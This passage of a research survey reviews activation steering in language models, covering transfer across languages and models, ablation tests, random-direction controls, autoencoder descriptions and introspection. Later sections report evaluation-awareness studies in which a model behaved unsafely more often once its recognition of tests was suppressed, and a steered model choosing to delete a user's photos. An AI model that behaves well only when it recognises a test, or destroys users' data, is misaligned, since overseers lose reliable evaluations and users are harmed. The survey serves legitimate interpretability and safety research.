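An edit can also transfer to new questions but change less than intended. If someone starts Gemma 2 2B's answer with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model usually continues with "Just kidding!" and then corrects the claim. Vectors trained on one such case removed phrases like "Just kidding!" from all the model's answers, including those to new questions, but the model still switched to correct information without announcing it.

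It may be possible to identify a good training example in advance. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and selects an example near the limit of the model's knowledge, where its answers vary between attempts. A vector trained on that one example reduced hallucination on images and questions not used in training.

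### From Python to TypeScript

One of the clearest examples of successful transfer involves programming languages. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) studies models that fill in missing type annotations, which state whether a variable holds, say, a number or text. Python and TypeScript both let programmers omit these annotations.

They took programs for which the model predicted the type correctly and made changes that don't affect what the program does, such as renaming a variable, until the prediction was wrong. The steering vector is the average activation on the original programs minus the average on the altered ones. They added this vector at five neighboring layers while the model worked on altered versions of other programs, all of which it got wrong without steering. Here are the percentages of predictions that steering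 corrected in StarCoderBase-1B.

| Change to the program | Python: own vector | Python: TypeScript vector | Python: random vector | TypeScript: own vector | TypeScript: Python vector | TypeScript: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Annotations removed | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Variables renamed | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All kinds of change | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

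For changes that renamed types, a vector from the other language worked about as well as one from the same language. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has learned a way of predicting types that applies to both languages.

The evidence is weaker for the other changes, because a random vector also corrects some predictions. With all kinds of change, the TypeScript vector corrected 27% of the Python predictions, 11 points more than a random vector. The Python vector beat a random one by 20 points, so a little over half of that advantage carried over. In the reverse direction the fraction was almost the same, 23 points out of 40. When variables were renamed, the Python vector did worse on TypeScript than a random one. The test included only predictions that were initially wrong, so it doesn't measure how many correct ones the vector would spoil. Lucchetti and Guha tested transfer between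 languages only in this small model.

### Human languages and other subjects

Steering vectors often work across human languages too. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) used vectors from one language to elicit metaphors, idioms, irony and sarcasm in others. The average success rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, with gains in 23 of 24 combinations of model and language. In Bengali, vectors from other languages consistently did worse than Bengali's own.

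*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) derived a sentiment direction from lists of positive and negative words and used it to steer text in eleven languages. Lists that combined several languages were especially important for languages with less training data, where English lists alone were less effective. Averaging over several languages presumably cancels much of what is specific to English.

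A steering vector can lose much of its effect when the subject changes, even within one language. Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. In the nine cases where the vector clearly worked on its own subject, it typically kept 46.5% of that effect on the other.

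The evidence conflicts on whether the similarity of two languages predicts how well a vector transfers between them. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found better transfer between languages that the model represents similarly. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, the average score on mathematics problems was 65.9 with a language's own vector, 63.6 with the most similar language's vector, 62.4 with a random vector and 62.1 with the least similar language's vector.

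*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) compared classifiers and steering vectors for grammatical correctness across 17 languages. A classifier trained on one language was less accurate on languages with more different grammars (correlation −0.66). The steering vectors also worked across languages, but their effect did not track grammatical distance. The results can differ because a model may not use all the information that a classifier can detect.

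### Neurons for a particular language

Component editing can also target a single language, since some neurons fire mainly on text in one language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, along with neurons tied to particular cultures. Predictions got worse mostly for the targeted language or culture and hardly at all for others. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

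In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether turning up a model's neurons for a language, such as Urdu, improves its performance in that language. They measured how often each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo fires in 16 languages and picked those that fire in only a few. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in another language while holding that language's neurons at their average or at a high value.

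Setting a language's neurons to their average value hardly ever helped. On XNLI, Llama's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and fell from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On questions about a Chinese passage, the share of exactly right answers fell from 56% to 10%. Training only the language's neurons worked no better than training random ones. In a side experiment, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) amplified neurons picked using the same dataset as the test and found no gain, though that dataset may have been too small to identify the right neurons.

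Mondal and colleagues also report that zeroing the neurons makes text harder to predict but does little harm to task performance. This holds for XNLI, where accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points with their main method of selecting neurons. But in question answering, zeroing the same neurons lowered the share of exactly right answers by 9 to 33 points in all six combinations of model and language. With another selection method, the losses never exceeded 5 points. The two methods chose largely different neurons, so any claim about "the Hindi neurons" depends on the method used to find them.

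A component can be necessary for writing in a language even if amplifying it doesn't make the model more capable. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move activations between language-specific regions and a region that languages share. Some of these neurons serve one language, while others serve several, particularly related ones. If much of the reasoning takes place in the shared region, amplifying neurons for one language would do little to improve that reasoning.

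### Function vectors and task vectors

A vector can also represent a whole task. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow", because the examples are pairs of opposites. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 are meant to compress such a task into a vector, so that the model can do it without examples in the prompt.

A *task vector* is the activation at one layer after the model has read five examples. It then replaces the activation at the same layer when the model runs on a prompt without examples.

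A *function vector* comes from attention heads. For each head, one averages its output over many prompts for the task. One then finds the heads whose average output does most to restore the right answer when the examples in the prompt are scrambled. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the best n heads, and one adds it to the activation:

h → h + λ Σ āⱼ

where āⱼ is the average output of head j and λ is the steering strength, normally 1.

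The original studies used only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The eleven tasks included opposites, past tenses, capitals and single-word translations. For each combination of model and task, they compared accuracy with a vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations passed each threshold at the best layer.

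| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for better settings more than doubled the number of combinations in which a function vector came close to the accuracy achieved with examples. Even then, nearly a quarter of combinations didn't reach half that accuracy. If anything, these figures overstate how well function vectors work, because they use the best of many settings on only 50 test items per task.

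Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by adjusting the output probabilities rather than editing activations. It compares the probabilities after the last layer with those implied by an earlier layer, and favors tokens whose probability has grown the most proportionally. Suppose the right answer's probability rises from 3% at the earlier layer to 30% at the last, while a wrong answer's rises from 20% to 40%. DoLa picks the right answer because its probability grew tenfold, while the wrong answer's only doubled.

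It had worked well in the first Llama models. Counting from the rounded scores for ten models, each at its best settings, the results were these:

| Test | Better with DoLa | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one right answer | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| FACTOR, completing news texts | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Llama 7B was the only model to gain on both tests. On FACTOR, most of the changes were a single point.

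Several assumptions behind these methods do not hold in general. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers does little to show which is right. Function vectors assume that a handful of heads carry a task. In a version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about an eighth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Both kinds of vector assume that the model will respond to them at some layer, but a few models didn't respond at any.

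The researchers also could not find out why models differ. They compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and other design features, but none explained the pattern. Further training to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. Task vectors did work reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

### Newer models, larger models and agents

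More recent work confirms that a method has to be fitted to each model. Raj found that the best layers were roughly in the middle of the Llama and Mistral models but about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) used the same procedure in three models to control which programming language or library they chose. The procedure gave nearly complete control of CodeGemma 7B but only partial control of the other two. Popular choices such as Python were easier to induce than rare ones.

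Results for steering a model's written reasoning also vary by model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models acknowledge a cue in the prompt that pointed to an answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors transferred between cues and datasets. In the newer Qwen 3.5 9B, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, so there was little effect to transfer.

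Moving the vector itself is harder still, because two models generally use different coordinates. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) converts vectors from one Gemma 2 model for use in another. In one test of steering between Czech and English, the 2B model was 42% accurate with its own vector and 2% accurate with one converted from the 9B model. For Bulgarian and English, the figures were 31% and 1%, though results were better for more common languages.

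Few tests go beyond small models. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) applied its method to Qwen3-30B-A3B and a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, and accuracy on three reasoning tests rose by 0.6 to 4.4 points. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that steering Gemma 2 improved consistency between languages more reliably in smaller models than in larger ones. The post on single-example vectors mentions a test on Gemini 1.5 by Alex Turner's group at Google DeepMind, in which trained vectors no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA. The largest open-weight model in any of these comparisons has 72 billion parameters.

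In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six models in ordinary chat and as agents, which act over several steps and here used dummy tools. The vectors still worked in agents, but the strength they needed changed. To reach half of the full effect, Llama 3.1 8B needed 21% more strength as an agent than in chat, while Gemma 3 12B needed 38% less.

Comparing steering's effects on agents and chat at a single strength can be very misleading. In one experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, the effect on the agent was ten times the effect in chat at a low strength, but 0.8 times at a high one. Pinto argues that researchers should measure the effect across the whole range of strengths in both settings. The experiment used dummy tools, so it provides little evidence about long, realistic tasks, in which a small disturbance at each step has more time to build up.

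### Predicting which edits will transfer

The edits that transferred best changed something that both settings require, such as the language of the answer or the rules for assigning types. Those that failed often depended on a feature of the original setting, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question or the quantities in a card game. This explanation is reasonable in hindsight, but it could predict transfer only if someone could tell beforehand which features a vector depends on. For example, few people would have guessed that a vector from a model's own risky choices in one game would keep only 7% of its effect in another.

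The cosine between two steering vectors only weakly predicts how an edit will transfer. Raj steered for each of the seven behaviors, measured the effect on the other six, and compared it with the cosine between the two vectors. Over 1,176 measurements, the correlation was 0.29. The cosine gave some indication of whether the second behavior would increase or decrease, but almost none of how much. In the work on written reasoning, one of Gemma's vectors transferred to other datasets even though it was not similar in direction to their vectors. Qwen's vectors were moderately similar but had no effect.

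Some apparent failures to transfer are due only to the choice of layer or strength, as with many of the function vectors and with Pinto's agents. Researchers should therefore search for a new layer and strength for the new task, language or model before concluding that a vector doesn't transfer. Varied examples also seem to help, as the multilingual word lists did for sentiment, though nobody has shown that they help with dispositions such as risk-taking. To establish a rule for when vectors transfer, researchers would have to vary how similar two tasks are, keep the answer format and the judge the same, and retune the strength each time, but none of these studies does all three.

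## What a successful edit shows about the model

An edit that is too unreliable for controlling a model can still be a useful experiment, as Jørgensen and Hansen argued for feature steering. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers need to know what the edit changed and what else could have caused the change. The edit doesn't have to work on every input or transfer to other tasks.

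### Adding and removing a direction

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behavior, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. A direction can pass only one of these tests. Suppose a model writes cheerfully whenever either of two directions is strongly active. Adding either one is sufficient, but removing one changes nothing while the other is active. If the model instead needs both directions, removing either one stops the behavior, but adding only one may not produce it.

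In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) ran both tests on Llama 3.3 70B. The 100 prompts conflicted mildly with the values developers usually train into models, for example by asking for a message with an unkind premise. For 42 of them, Llama asked clarifying questions instead of answering, which Jalal-Kamali calls derailing. A panel of language models labeled the responses.

Jalal-Kamali used half of the prompts to compute the direction, which was the difference in mean activations between prompts that derailed and prompts that didn't. The activations came from layer 40 of 80, just before the answer began. Jalal-Kamali then added the direction at every token while Llama answered the other half of the prompts.

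| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that derailed | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Adding the direction roughly doubled the rate of the behavior compared with no steering. The increase from 0% to 86% in the paper's abstract is larger because it starts from the strongest steering in the opposite direction.

For the removal test, Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction at all 80 layers so that later layers couldn't write it back. The two halves of the prompts then swapped roles.

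| Derailed answers out of 50 | No edit | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second test half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Each direction came from one half of the prompts and was tested on the other, so the result can't be an accident of the prompts used to build the direction. The two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Adding and subtracting the steering vector had opposite effects, which a general disturbance to the model would not explain.

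Removing a random direction hardly changed the number of derailed answers, so the drop depends on which direction is removed. With the fitted edit, 14 answers in the first half stopped derailing and 2 started. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. In the second half, 18 stopped and none started.

However, the random control is limited because it probably removed much less of the activation than the fitted edit did. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, the part of an activation along a random direction is typically only about 1/90 of the activation's length. The random edit still changed the wording of 42 answers in one half and 44 in the other, but a stricter control would remove as much of the activation as the fitted edit did, along some other direction.

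Some answers still derailed after the ablation, so the direction carries most of the behavior but isn't strictly necessary for it.

These tests are still necessary when a direction is known to detect a concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that separate texts with and without a concept very well but consistently steer the model the opposite way. They developed a way to identify such directions without generating text. Flipping the signs of these directions improved the attention-head method from *Inference-Time Intervention* in 27 of 30 experiments.

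### States that no prompt produces

At a strength of 12, Jalal-Kamali's steering vector was about as long as the activation it was added to. Such a push may put the model into a state that it would never reach by reading text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, in an exact sense, this nearly always happens. Their theorem for difference-in-means vectors assumes that:

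- the neurons' non-linear function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, as GELU and tanh do but ReLU doesn't;
- the model's weights started as random draws from a continuous distribution, and training took a finite number of gradient steps;
- the vector comes from a fixed set of prompts, with at least two in each group, and is added at every token;
- the computer does exact arithmetic, with no rounding.

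Take any two different prompts. Let r̃ be the steered activation on one, r′ the ordinary activation on the other, and Θ the model's weights. The squared distance between the activations is

g(Θ) = ‖r̃(Θ) − r′(Θ)‖²

Under the assumptions, g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g isn't zero, so the second case holds. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

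If ordinary activations are pictured as dots on a sheet of paper, a dot moved by an arbitrary amount will almost never land exactly on another, even if it moves only a millionth of a millimeter. The theorem covers vectors too weak to change a single word of the output, so it can't show that prompts are unable to produce the steered *behavior*, although Mishra and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. They leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered activation.

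The experiments used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer and an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activations match, then moves to the next position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. Choosing the token with the nearest activations at each position usually gave back the original prompt, which produced an unsteered answer.

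This search covers only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also placed as many as 64 examples of the steered behavior before the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model began to show the behavior, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a more direct search. It looks for text that, when added to the end of a prompt, brings the activations close to the steered ones. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the text reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and worked well on other prompts and models. The match was weaker for a second behavior. So a prompt can sometimes produce the same behavior as a steering vector without producing the same activations. Steering can also produce behavior that doesn't occur when the same direction is active without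 steering.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) derived a direction for pain by comparing sentences about painful situations with several kinds of control sentences. When they added it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B, the model chose 75% of the time to press a button that deletes the user's poems and family photos rather than one that does nothing. The direction is also active without steering when a user insults or dismisses the model, but in 560 choices after such conversations, the model never pressed the harmful button.

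### Dormant paths

An edit can also work through a part of the model that plays no role on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can make a direction look as if the model uses it when it doesn't.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for cheerful texts and −1 for flat ones, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is 0 for every text, but later layers would respond to any other value. A researcher tests the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which separates the two kinds of text perfectly. Removing v from the cheerful activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The researcher concludes that the model was using v to represent cheerfulness, although the later layers never read the coordinate that distinguished cheerful texts from flat ones.

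In this example, the difference in means would be (2, 0), and adding it would have no effect. Vectors trained to change the output are more likely to use a dormant path, because training rewards the change however it is produced. But a large enough multiple of a difference in means could also activate one. Suppose a neuron fires only when the activation's component along some direction exceeds 5. If that component never goes above 4 on ordinary texts, the neuron stays dormant until steering pushes the component past 5.

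An edit can change a model's behavior through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Comparing the edit with random directions doesn't rule this out, since most random directions won't activate that path. Better evidence would come from checking whether the components that respond to the edit also respond when the behavior occurs naturally.

### What a random direction rules out

Even without dormant paths, a vector's effect may not be due to the concept it is named after. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed *SteerCheck* to test this. Their main example is a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, which they made by contrastive activation addition and applied at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B.

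They compared the steering vector with 960 random directions of three kinds. The first kind could point anywhere. The second lay within the space spanned by the eight directions along which the activations vary most. They made the third kind by rebuilding the steering vector after randomly reversing the differences between some training pairs. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

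The real vector raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average over 128 questions. Here is how the random directions did:

| Random directions | 95th percentile of effect | Exceeded the real vector | Cosine with it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Randomly reversed pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

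The vector clearly beat the first two kinds, but its difference from the third was not significant at the 1% level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

Randomly reversing pairs doesn't completely erase the concept. The differences for the two restaurants were (3, 3) and (3, 5), which average to (3, 4). Reversing the first gives an average of (0, 1), whose cosine with (3, 4) is still 0.8. More of the original direction survives when the pairs agree more closely. All four random vectors that beat the real one had cosines with it above 0.8. Luo and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the significance test, but it limits what the test can distinguish.

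Random directions drawn from the whole space have the opposite problem. They are easy to outperform because, in thousands of dimensions, almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Across all 960 directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the steering vector, an angle of more than 70 degrees, had 73% of its effect on average. If a steering vector outperforms random directions, then its direction matters, but many quite different directions might work nearly as well.

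The vector's name may also be misleading. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. A vector against sycophancy should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. They scored each model in two ways. The vector helped with mistaken users in all four results, but in three it also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right. This looks more like a tendency to contradict the user than greater accuracy. When people rated written answers instead, DeepSeek passed both parts of the test, while Qwen showed no clear improvement with mistaken users.

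Some researchers give directions more cautious names. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a direction that raised the share of faithful answers from Gemma 3 27B from 76% to 93%. The paper calls it an "override direction" because it does not appear to represent faithfulness as a value.

The number of random directions tested also matters. Tagliabue and colleagues first compared their pain vector with ten random directions, pooled. The model was offered five buttons that promised to relieve its pain but also did harm, and the pain vector produced more harmful choices than the random directions on all five. They later tested 100 random directions one by one. Across the five buttons, the pain vector led to the harmful choice 44% of the time and the median random direction 22%, but 22 of the 100 led to it at least as often as the pain vector. On four other choices that didn't promise relief,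 at most 5 of the 100 matched the pain vector.

The steered model pressed a button again much more often if the first press hadn't switched the steering off. The gap was 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 points with random vectors, so the model's choices depended on whether steering was on, not on whether the vector represented pain. The extra presses therefore don't show that the model was seeking relief from pain.

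### When removing a direction changes nothing

Tagliabue and colleagues also removed the pain direction from the weights of 25 models and checked that nothing remained along it. They then gave the models 100 conversations with a hostile user. In 24 of the models, the answers stayed essentially the same.

They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The unedited models had shown no distress in these conversations. The models mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings, so the ablation had no distress to remove. Jalal-Kamali's test was informative because more than 40% of the answers derailed before the edit. If none had, the count would have been zero after the edit whether or not derailing depended on the direction.

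The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which began treating some of the hostility as a joke after Tagliabue and colleagues removed two versions of the pain direction. It did this in 26 of 100 answers, and in none when they instead removed directions for fear or negative emotion, or a random direction. A test that measured only whether distress fell would have missed this change.

A better removal test would begin with prompts that reliably produce the behavior. Even then, a null result could be due to self-repair.

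### Turning a vector into text

The simplest way to interpret a vector is to take its dot product with every token's output vector and list the tokens with the highest scores. For the pain direction, the list included "hurt", "worthless" and the French word "douleur".

A list of the words a vector favors can mislead, because later layers change the vector's effect. A second version of the pain direction, built from more rigidly worded sentences, favored words such as "burning" and "torture". When Tagliabue and colleagues steered with it, the models wrote about worthlessness and being overwhelmed, and almost never mentioned the body.

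*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in whole sentences. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The idea is that if the second model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain what was in the activation.

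But the two models could also develop a private code. If the first always writes "pineapple" when the activation represents French, the second can learn to turn "pineapple" back into that activation. The reconstruction would then be accurate even though the description is wrong. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this. Training normally starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. When training started from implausible statements instead, the autoencoder reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the description is true.

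A description may also be plausible because the model that writes it is using its own knowledge to fill in what such an activation would probably contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

Steering can be used to check an autoencoder's descriptions, because the experimenter knows which concept was added. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add vectors for known concepts while Qwen reads ordinary documents. Another model then judges whether the autoencoder's description mentions the concept. Before the test, the researchers dropped xylophones from the list of concepts because the xylophone vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. The test can show that a description reflects a strong signal, but not that the rest of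 the description is true.

*VERS* (2026) edits the description of an activation, turns the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and uses the resulting direction for steering. If steering reliably produced the effect the edited words describe, that would be evidence that the description captures something the model uses, though the comparison should include edits that change the wording but keep the meaning.

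### Steering models that recognize tests

Developers use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. They add a vector that suppresses this recognition and repeat the test. According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests but behaved unsafely more often when steered this way. With one vector, misaligned behavior reached 8% in one trial.

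One explanation is that recognizing the test had restrained the model's behavior. Another is that the vector disturbed the model in some other way. In the button experiments, even random vectors made Qwen choose harmful options it otherwise almost never chose. A fair comparison therefore needs many other vectors that disturb the model about as much. Mishra and colleagues would also caution against treating the 8% under steering as an estimate of what users could cause with prompts.

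Good behavior under steering is reassuring only if the model recognized the test before steering and the vector suppressed that recognition. A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognize them, because the vector might have changed only what it writes.

### Concept injection and introspection

Steering can also test whether models have access to their own internal states. A model's account of itself is hard to check in ordinary conversation because nobody knows the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this by adding a vector for a known concept and asking the model about its state. Models sometimes detected the concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

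Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. Detecting that something unusual has happened is more interesting.

Whether a model reports an injected concept depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied any injection in its answers, although its residual stream contained signs that it had detected one. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, improving from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common.

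In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that models may only be detecting that something is odd. They found that models could not reliably tell whether their activations or the input text had been manipulated. A model that reacts the same way to a strange sentence and a strange activation isn't necessarily monitoring its own states.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The study added a concept vector at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token it was. Three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was low when the concept's name was put in the text instead of steering, so the models weren't just looking for the word. They could still have been looking for whichever token was unusual, the explanation Singh and colleagues favor.

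*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of such experiments, many of which Shiller repeated on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors, including how a model has learned to talk about itself, can account for much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models whose activations only their developers can edit, so Shiller argues that those developers have to show that their models are different.
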